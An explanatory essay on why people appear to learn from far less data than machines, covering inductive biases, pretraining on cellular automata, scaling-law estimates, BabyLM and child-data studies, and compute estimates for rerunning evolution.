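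They also tested the network on longer strings. After training on 1,000 examples of a's followed by equally many b's, with at most 16 of each, the network could tell when a string should end only if the string had no more than 38 of each letter. With 100,000 examples, the limit was 45. The explicit program had learned the rule, which works for any length. McCoy and Griffiths's test had not revealed this difference because it used only the 25 most frequent strings of each language.

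Such failures would be rare, since only about one string in five million in the training distribution has more than 38 of each letter. But a child who had learned to match pairs would not lose the ability at 39, so the network had not fully acquired the bias its designers intended. By the broad definition Griffiths uses elsewhere, the starting weights are still an inductive bias, because they influence what the network learns from ten strings. The disagreement is about how long that influence lasts. For a brain, the corresponding question is whether genes only set the initial connections or also continue to influence how those connections change.

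### Patterns before words

Practice problems need not resemble the final task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns generated by cellular automata before showing them any text. A cellular automaton is a grid in which each cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. They used 12 by 12 grids of cells with ten possible states, and generated a new random rule for every sequence. A model could not have memorised the rule, so it had to work it out from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

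The models first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns (a token is the small unit of data that a model processes, such as part of a word). They then needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens of ordinary text to learn as much as models without this training. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, a speed-up of 1.6 means about 37 billion fewer tokens, which is more than 200 times the number of pattern tokens. The patterns were even better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of additional text.

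The researchers traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, which let a model relate each token to earlier ones. Resetting these layers after the practice did the most damage. Compared with random networks, the practised ones also had 22 times as many attention units that link the current token to its previous appearance, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern.

So a prior can greatly reduce the data a model needs without containing any facts about the world. From the practice, a model mainly learns that a sequence probably follows a hidden rule that it can find by looking back. The program that generates the patterns is also short, so this kind of preparation would take up little room in a genome. The best preparation depended on what the models learned next, with complicated patterns helping most for web text and simpler ones for computer code.

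The evidence on scale is mixed. On one collection of web text, the practice improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8.6 per cent in a model with 400 million parameters but by only 5.8 per cent in one with 3 billion. On the educational pages, the improvement grew from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion. The gains on reasoning tests were sometimes small. For example, the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. The largest current models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters and far more data, and could learn the same habits from text alone.

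### Biases that people write in

Researchers can also build what they know about a task directly into a machine. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, a solver sees two to four pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most programs read the grids as a string of symbols. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated them as pictures instead.

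Their small network of 18 million parameters was designed around several assumptions about space. It encoded the row and column of each cell, processed neighbouring cells together, and trained on copies of each puzzle at different positions and sizes. These assumptions raised its score from 26.8 to 54.5 per cent. Varying the size alone contributed 6.2 points. A combination of several networks scored 60.4 per cent, about the same as the average person.

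Hu and colleagues compared scores after the same amount of training data, so they did not measure how much the assumptions reduced the data needed. They trained their network only on ARC puzzles, but they used about 400,000 grid pairs, mostly from a program that generates new examples of the 400 training puzzles. The program's writers had to understand each puzzle first. The network also trained for about 70 seconds on each new puzzle before answering.

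A larger version with 66 million parameters did slightly worse, at 53.0 per cent, because it fitted the training puzzles too closely. In the same comparison, a system built on Grok 4, a language model thought to have 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 79.6 per cent. The right assumptions about space let a tiny network compete with much larger ones but did not give it the highest score.

In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built much more into their game-playing program, EMPA. It started with the assumptions that the world contains objects, that some of them act on purpose, that collisions have effects and that a game has a goal. It used these assumptions to propose rules for an unfamiliar game, tested the rules by playing and planned its moves by simulating the most probable ones. On 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people, within minutes of play, while the deep-learning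 programs of the time needed vastly more experience.

This was strong evidence that the right prior can close the gap between people and machines. But EMPA received a list of the objects on the screen and did not have to find them among the pixels, and its language for describing rules was well suited to the way the games had been written. Its programmers would have had to add new concepts for it to handle most other tasks. Nobody has shown that such a hand-written theory can be extended to the variety of tasks that current language models perform.

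Curiosity is a much more compact bias to build in. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching situations it had predicted badly. Without any points from the game, it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Such a reward helps most when the game gives almost no guidance. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, and a well-known program from 2015 scored zero. In 2018 a program that Yuri Burda and colleagues built with a curiosity reward exceeded the average human score.

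Their program needed roughly two billion frames of play, which is more than a year of continuous gaming. Curiosity made a nearly impossible task possible, but the program still learned far less efficiently than a person. Curiosity also distracted the program when researchers put a television showing random images in a simulated maze. The program was drawn to the screen because it could never learn to predict the next image. Curiosity still helped at a larger scale. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which combined curiosity with several other methods, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, although it needed nearly 80 billion frames.

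### Does more computing make biases unnecessary?

The best-known argument against building knowledge into machines is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It draws on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into their programs.
2. This helps at first, and is satisfying.
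3. Later it holds the programs back, because they become complicated and make poor use of additional computing power.
4. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
5. So general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually win.

The program AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

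In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, on image recognition. The transformers were a few percentage points behind after training on 1.3 million images, but ahead after training on 300 million.

A built-in bias can help a learner at first and hold it back later. Suppose a general learner's error after n examples is 10/n, and a biased learner's is 0.05 + 1/n. The biased learner learns ten times as fast, but its assumption is slightly wrong, so its error never falls below 5 per cent. Its error is lower than the general learner's until n = 180 and higher after that. If the assumption were exactly right, the 0.05 would disappear and the biased learner would always have the lower error, though the gap would shrink as n grew. Sutton's argument is therefore strongest against biases that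 are somewhat wrong, in fields where data are plentiful, and gives no reason to expect a correct bias to become harmful.

Sutton's warning also applies better to some of these experiments than to others. EMPA's theory of objects and goals is the sort of thing he warns about. But no researcher decided what biases the evolved networks should contain. Those biases came from selection or training, which are forms of the search and learning that Sutton recommends. The same is true of whatever evolution put into the human brain. Giving a machine a prior found in this way would follow his advice, with the search divided into a slow outer part and a fast inner one.

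But people still choose where to search. Lee and colleagues decided that cellular automata might be good preparation, and McCoy and Griffiths that simple grammars should be more probable. Sutton himself acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few general assumptions, such as convolution. Even language models are a doubtful case, because they use enormous amounts of computing but also depend on text full of human knowledge. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that, because of this dependence, systems that learn from their own experience may overtake them.

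Finding a prior by search also uses computing power that could have gone into ordinary training. The cellular automata saved as much computing power in a single training run as they had required, while the evolved networks of Midler and Pan Vazquez would have to be reused thousands of times to do the same. Evolution's long search is reasonable because every member of a species benefits from the result. A company that trains one model and then runs millions of copies is in a similar position.

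Priors are also more useful where data cannot grow along with computing power. A Go program can generate more data by playing itself for as long as its owners can pay for the computing. But a robot learning in a real kitchen breaks things, which limits how much it can practice, and a doctor may see only a few dozen patients with a rare disease. A bias that stops mattering after 300 million images could still be decisive in a field that will never have more than a thousand.

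## Do people really learn from far less data than machines?

Experiments on built-in biases compare one network with another. Comparing a network with a person is harder because people disagree about what counts as the person's data.

Patel counts words. In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, he assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 of them an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

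2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18. Companies train their most capable language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold.

Both counts are rough. A million-fold difference would require training a model on about 200 trillion tokens, but developers of the leading open models report using 15 to 40 trillion. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by the age of 18. The lower token count reduces the ratio and the lower word count raises it, which leaves it between 120,000 and 1.1 million.

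Patel's other main example is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He says that even if the previous 16 years of life count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its driving system engaged. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours and Tesla's is about 3,600 times, so Patel's estimate fits only Tesla.

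Miles on the road are also a poor measure of training data. Most of them are uneventful, and Waymo trains on billions of simulated miles too. The comparison assumes that both learners end up driving equally well. New teenage drivers crash several times as often per mile as experienced adults, and a robotaxi company could not stay in business with that record.

### Four explanations

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. It doesn't mention Patel's essay, but it covers the same examples and attributes the gap mainly to four causes:

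1. People bring years of experience to each new task, while the network often starts from nothing.
2. People probably plan and practise inside a learned model of the world.
3. The brain has far more connections than any network has parameters.
4. Evolution supplied useful biases and drives.

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of inborn rewards the post also discusses, objected in the comments. He agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But he pointed out that nobody can take a general learning program, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argued that if this were possible, it would have been a much easier way to build a self-driving car. In his view, even if both had the same data, the brain would still do something that no existing algorithm can.

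The post replied that such a program might be too large for a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. A small network may need more data to compensate for its size. The post gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is roughly 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so success would undermine most of Patel's comparison. But Byrnes can fairly say that no one has done it yet.

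### What players know before they start

The evidence for the first explanation comes largely from an experiment with a video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and opens a door. They gave players no instructions. The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 new players.

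| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides what the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the hidden background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
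| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The true average time to finish this version may be above 20 minutes, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay.

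To check whether the masked games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller set of games to a program that uses curiosity-driven exploration. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to its performance. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional layers rely on visual similarity.

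Familiar cues therefore save people a lot of time, but they may not explain most of the gap. In a simple game that both people and the program could finish, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a ratio of about 1,300. After the researchers disguised the objects, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, which reduced the ratio to about 600. Masking all the cues slowed people 11-fold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the simple game, the ratio would still be about 120. Part of that remaining gap may come from knowledge the masking could not remove, since players still knew that things fall, that the arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

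The experiment also cannot separate inborn from learned knowledge, because the players were adults. They must have learned that keys open doors. But the more general assumptions, that separate objects are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike, mattered more. Dubey and colleagues note that infants show signs of these assumptions before they recognise particular objects. An inherited bias towards objects could explain that order, but so could learning, since babies see objects all day long.

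Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 players walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around them. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much do the senses add?

A child also sees, hears and touches things while learning words. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as there was in a large text corpus. The LessWrong post corrects several of his numbers. It takes the optic nerve's output as about 10 bits per fibre per second, based on measurements of guinea-pig eyes, and allows for the overlap between two eyes. By the age of 12, a child would have received

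12 million bits per second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or 300 terabytes. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 20 terabytes of information if each token carries four bits. On this count the child has had 15 times as much data as the language model, so the gap does not just close but reverses.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting all the senses. At four bits per token, the post's visual total equals 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more. The difference depends mostly on how much detail is counted. A room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and the post's total includes most of that repetition.

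Patel and Byrnes both answer that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the large amount of sensory data cannot be what makes people clever. Byrnes also cites deafblind people, and estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of all sensory data. By that estimate, a child blind from birth receives less than 1 per cent of the usual amount, and the model's text contains about seven times as much data as the child receives. But the post estimates that the other senses supply about as much data as vision, in which case even the blind child would receive far more than the model. The strength of the argument in bits therefore depends on vision's share of sensory data, which neither side has measured.

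Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman (1985) studied a girl blind from birth who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands and understood that other people look with their eyes. She had learned a good deal about sight without any visual data. Her case shows that people do not need most of the data their eyes deliver, though she still had touch, movement and conversation, which a text-only model lacks.

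The deafblind cases are harder to interpret. Helen Keller, who graduated from college in 1904, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many children who are deafblind from birth have other disabilities or little access to language, so their development does not show the effect of lacking two senses by itself.

Patel also says that deaf people who sign take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. He may be undercounting, since signs are words, and a deaf child in a signing family sees them all day. Too little language of any kind clearly does harm. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues found that deaf adults who had little language as young children were worse at sign language later than people who became deaf after learning to speak. The amount of sensory data seems to matter much less than whether some of it includes language.

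### Practice in the imagination

The post's second explanation is that people learn more from each experience by imagining other experiences. A program with a world model does something similar. It learns to predict what would happen after each possible action and then practises on its own predictions.

Such programs can learn from little real experience. EfficientZero V2 (2024) played 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours per game. Its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, and it beat people in 15 of the games. People still did better than every such program in nine games, mostly those with large mazes or rare rewards. In Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. Another program, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game during training.

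Byrnes does not think imagined practice explains the human advantage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would count all 40 million, because the program had to go through them to become good. A person who replays a chess game mentally is hardly paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it. At one game a minute, day and night, 40 million games would take 76 years. One commenter suggested that the brain might run much faster simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible.

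Which count is right depends on the purpose. For training a robot, only the number of real attempts needs to be kept low, and world models already reduce it greatly. Byrnes's count is more informative about whether brains learn in a better way, because two hours of real play can be accompanied by far more simulated practice than any person could do.

### How much would a larger network help?

Larger networks need less data to reach the same level. The brain has about 15 times as many synapses as the largest models are rumoured to have parameters, and the post counts this among the main reasons for the gap. Patel replies that even an unlimited network would need only about ten times less data. His figure follows from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the Chinchilla scaling law, named after one of their models:

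L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to hundreds of training runs. The second term falls as the network grows, and the third falls as the data grow.

The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer who spends it in the best way has nothing to gain by making the network 1 per cent larger and the data 1 per cent smaller, or the reverse. That is true when

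α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

so the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. In an unlimited network the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the whole sum without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β,

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The greatest possible saving depends only on the two exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants after finding that the original fit had stopped too early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found nearly the same constants with three different ways of counting parameters, so the choice among them hardly affects the answer.

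The form of the law may also be wrong, because it treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that its errors are largest when one is very large and the other small, which is the situation that matters here. Their improved version raises the sum of the two terms to a power. This doesn't change the derivation, so the same expression applies with their exponents.

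| Source of the constants | α | β | Greatest saving of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a network 15 times as large would need about four times less data. Many models are too small for their data because small models are cheaper to run, and enlarging one of these would save more. A network of unlimited size could match a model trained on ten times the ideal number of tokens with about 29 times less data, which is still far short of 100,000 times less.

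The calculation extrapolates the law far beyond the evidence. A person with 150 trillion synapses who learns from 200 million words has one word for every 750,000 synapses, and no one has trained a network at that ratio. The nearest cases don't favour the size explanation. Five of Hoffmann's runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were so much higher than the law predicts that Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the fit.

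Equal loss is also a strange standard for comparing machines with people. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022, and even a lifetime of reading would not bring a person to their loss. Patel's argument shows that making today's networks larger will not make them learn from as little data as people do, but it leaves open how much data a differently designed machine would need, or how much a network needs for the things people are good at. Byrnes accepts that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doubts it for other reasons, including that people keep learning all their lives.

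### Giving a machine a chick's or a child's experience

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by training a network on what a young animal or child experienced. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this with chicks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single object, which turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week they recognised it from 11 new ranges of angles.

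The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded 80,000 images of what it would see. They trained vision transformers to treat views within 300 milliseconds of each other as similar. Most versions then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Convolutional networks scored about 7 per cent higher than these transformers, so stronger built-in assumptions helped somewhat.

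If a chick's brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second, the 80,000 images amount to little more than two hours of looking. A chick that sleeps half the time would get about 430,000 images on its first day and about 3 million in its first week. The network, however, went through its images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, a number of the same order as the chick's first week.

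The test was easier for the networks in one respect, because they were given labels and the chicks were not. To get an answer from each network, Pandey and colleagues trained a final layer on thousands of labelled images of both objects, usually from all but one of the ranges of angles. With labelled images from only one range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks, and with no labels at all they did better than chance. The study shows that a chick's visual experience contains enough information for a fairly general learner to learn the task. The chicks may have needed less of that experience, since nobody measured how early in the week they could have passed.

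Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life, and the network learned by matching 600,000 frames with the 37,500 utterances heard at the time. It then had to pick which of four pictures went with a word. On frames from the child's own videos it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A standard model trained on 400 million captioned images got 66.7 per cent.

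That is impressive for so little data, but the network had learned only to link common nouns to pictures. It scored just 34.7 per cent on pictures of objects on a plain background, unlike those in the videos. The test did not cover grammar or conversation.

BabyLM, an annual competition now in its fourth year, invites researchers to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is about what a child might hear by early adolescence. A common test of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

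*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviewed the results. The best model was right on 81 per cent of pairs after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90 per cent. Progress has been slow. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in the competition's new multilingual track was 80.75 per cent in May.

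Most ordinary grammar can therefore be learned from about as many words as a child hears, without trillions of tokens, but rarer constructions cannot, at least by these networks. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test based on the sentences that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar. Such models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the text from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Children avoid the tempting wrong rule for forming questions and handle such sentences by the age of five.

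The conditions also differ from a child's, in some ways that help the models and others that hinder them. Most models are trained on the same text several times, so a limit of 100 million words can mean a billion words of training. Only about 10 per cent of the best model's text was speech to children, and a third was written by another language model. But the models have no one to talk to, and most cannot see. Adding pictures has not helped so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry with images beat the organisers' baseline.

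The grammar test may be too easy to reveal the rest of the gap. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first year's winners scored higher than Llama 2, a model trained on about two trillion tokens. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter model on the sentence pairs but fell short of both it and people on tests of understanding. One of the papers honoured that year found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

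### From scratch, after school and from a prompt

These studies all concern learning from scratch, but people more often ask how fast an educated person learns a new skill. Here Patel sees no excuse for how much more teaching and practice machines need. A programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors, but AI companies, he writes, employ hundreds of experts for each new skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for something as narrow as turning old documents into tidy Word files. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

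This comparison is fairer than the word counts, because the model has already been trained on more text than any person has read. But companies may buy more examples than a model needs, since they sell the model to millions of customers who expect it to work every time, and another thousand examples cost little compared with that revenue. A useful measurement would count how many examples a person and a trained model each need to become equally reliable at a task that is new to both.

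Within a prompt, however, a current model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a programming tool after reading its manual once, as the LessWrong post points out. The model's parameters don't change while it does this. It relies on the text in the prompt, so it needs the same text again in the next session. A person who learns a card game for an evening may also forget much of it, but usually remembers some.

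This quick kind of learning is itself a product of enormous training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the BabyLM models with examples in prompts, but found that the ability does not develop reliably from so little text. They cite earlier work in which the attention units responsible appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Patel's count, that is 12 to 25 childhoods' worth of words. Children learn from single examples after hearing far fewer. The amount needed need not be fixed, though. Lee and colleagues' models developed many more of these units after training on 164 million tokens of cellular automata, before any training on text.

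### Is progress coming from data or from algorithms?

Patel doubts that machines have become much better at learning in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data, and that reinforcement learning is largely another way to produce data, since a program generates many attempts and trains on those that succeed. As evidence, he points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that catching up would be harder if training tricks were what mattered, because a rival can copy data by asking a public model questions but cannot copy its training tricks that way.

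By contrast, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

Kaplan can see inside a leading laboratory, while Patel has to infer what happens there. Patel's inference from the short lag is weak, because training tricks also spread through publications and people who change jobs. But the two views may conflict less than they seem. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a given ability requires. A better way of selecting or generating data also reduces the computing power required, so one person can call it an algorithm and another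 data. And a method that halves the computing power may leave the number of examples unchanged, so Kaplan could be right about progress and Patel about sample efficiency.

Developers have also had little reason to use less data while new text was easy to get. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. The post also describes a 2025 method in which a model learns to write new documents related to those it already has, then trains on both. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text, but took extra computing power.

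BabyLM allows a small test of whether a better algorithm can reduce the data needed, because its organisers trained two designs on the same collections of text. One was GPT-2, from 2019. The other was GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 competition and learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Charpentier and colleagues report that the best GPT-BERT model trained on 10 million words averaged 57.3 on the language tests, slightly above the 55.4 averaged by GPT-2 trained on 100 million. GPT-BERT did worse on separate measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's. The organisers had also trained GPT-2 as a simple baseline, so tuning it carefully might have narrowed the gap on the language tests.

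## Does evolutionary history limit what machines can learn?

A machine that learns less efficiently than a person can still end up better than any person. AlphaZero needed 40 million practice games, but no human can beat it. It therefore helps to distinguish three standards. A machine matches human performance if it does a task as well as people do, however long it trained. It matches human sample efficiency if it learns the task from as little experience as people need. It may also exceed people by either measure. An argument that rules out one of these need not rule out the others.

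### Does a machine need a brain-like structure?

Zador ended his 2019 paper by claiming that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of tasks that people happen to be good at. He compared computers to aeroplanes, which fly faster, higher and further than any bird but cannot plunge into a lake after a fish or pounce silently on a mouse.

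If "matching" means reproducing everything people do, Zador may be right, but a machine can be useful without that, just as airplanes are useful even though they can't catch fish as birds do. If it means doing people's work as well as they do, the conclusion doesn't follow, because different mechanisms can do the same job, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. Zador also knows of no theoretical principle that rules out an algorithm powerful enough to learn from the raw, unlabelled data a child receives. He suggests that training a network does the work of both evolution and learning, perhaps much faster than natural evolution did.

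Progress has not followed the order he expected. In 2019 he wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He proposed the intelligence of a mouse as the next goal, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away. Language models reached research mathematics before any robot could live like a mouse. These models have little in common with the cortex in their design, so language and mathematics evidently did not require a brain-like structure, though physical skills still might.

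Erden and Faltings point out that when a network learns a new task, training adjusts the whole network to suit that task, and nothing protects what it learned before. Evolution can change one part of an animal and leave the rest alone, because genes control development in modules. In one experiment, changing the pathways that regulate eye development made fairly complete eye-like structures grow on a fruit fly's wings. Engineers usually get around the problem by storing old examples and mixing them with the new ones. Erden and Faltings object that an agent that meets millions of situations would have to store and replay more and more examples. This is a handicap for a robot that has to learn on the job. A company that keeps its data can retrain its models without losing performance, though retraining takes time and money.

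### Would machines have to repeat evolution's search?

Another argument starts from the cost of the search that produced brains. Ajeya Cotra estimated this cost in 2020, in a report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Nervous systems have existed for between 600 million and a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor over that time was tiny, with a brain like that of a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. If each brain performs 10,000 operations (additions or multiplications) per second, the total is

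10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Including larger brains would not change this estimate much. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second, about as much as the worms' 10²⁵, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

Performing 10⁴¹ operations is not feasible with present-day technology. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic puts most of the company's 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, at least 10¹⁵ times fewer. Present-day AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take about 10²⁹ joules. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt that collects criticisms of Cotra's figure, estimates that Earth has 4 × 10²⁴ joules available from the Sun each year. The calculation would therefore use about 25,000 years' worth of that energy.

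But Cotra meant the figure as a rough upper bound. Engineers should need no more than this if their methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave the figure a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. It would imply a limit on machines only if it were treated as a minimum.

The figure could be too low even as an estimate of the computation a rerun would need. Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation would have to include those too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Running it for the whole period would add about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible, but a single game could not hold 10²¹ animals. If each worm needed its own world as detailed as Minecraft's, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations.

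A reader replying to Sempere's post on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks very simple games might be enough for intelligence to evolve. Simulating the neurons already takes 10²⁵ operations per second, and another 4 × 10²⁴ for the surroundings would add only 40%. That allows 4,000 operations per second for each animal's world, less than half of what its brain uses. The disagreement is therefore about how rich a world has to be before intelligence is useful in it, and nobody knows.

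Ege Erdil started from energy instead. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum energy set by physics. Dividing Earth's yearly energy by this minimum gives 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the number by about eleven powers of ten, because living things compute far less efficiently than the physical limit and use only part of the energy. That leaves 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body and got a slightly lower estimate than Cotra's.

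Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons eight years before Cotra did. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons in all living animals, about a tenth of them in insects, and estimated that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The range depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The inputs they list give 10³⁴ at the lower end, not 10³¹. Multiplying these speeds by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives total operations, which can be compared with Cotra's totals.

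| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, used as efficiently as by a human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Earth's energy, used as efficiently as by a human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Nervous systems of worm-like ancestors (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons of all animals (inputs from Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Earth's energy, reduced from the physical minimum (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
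| Cotra's figure, if Earth was unusually lucky (Erdil) | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings (a blogger called Meandering Moose) | 10⁶⁰ |

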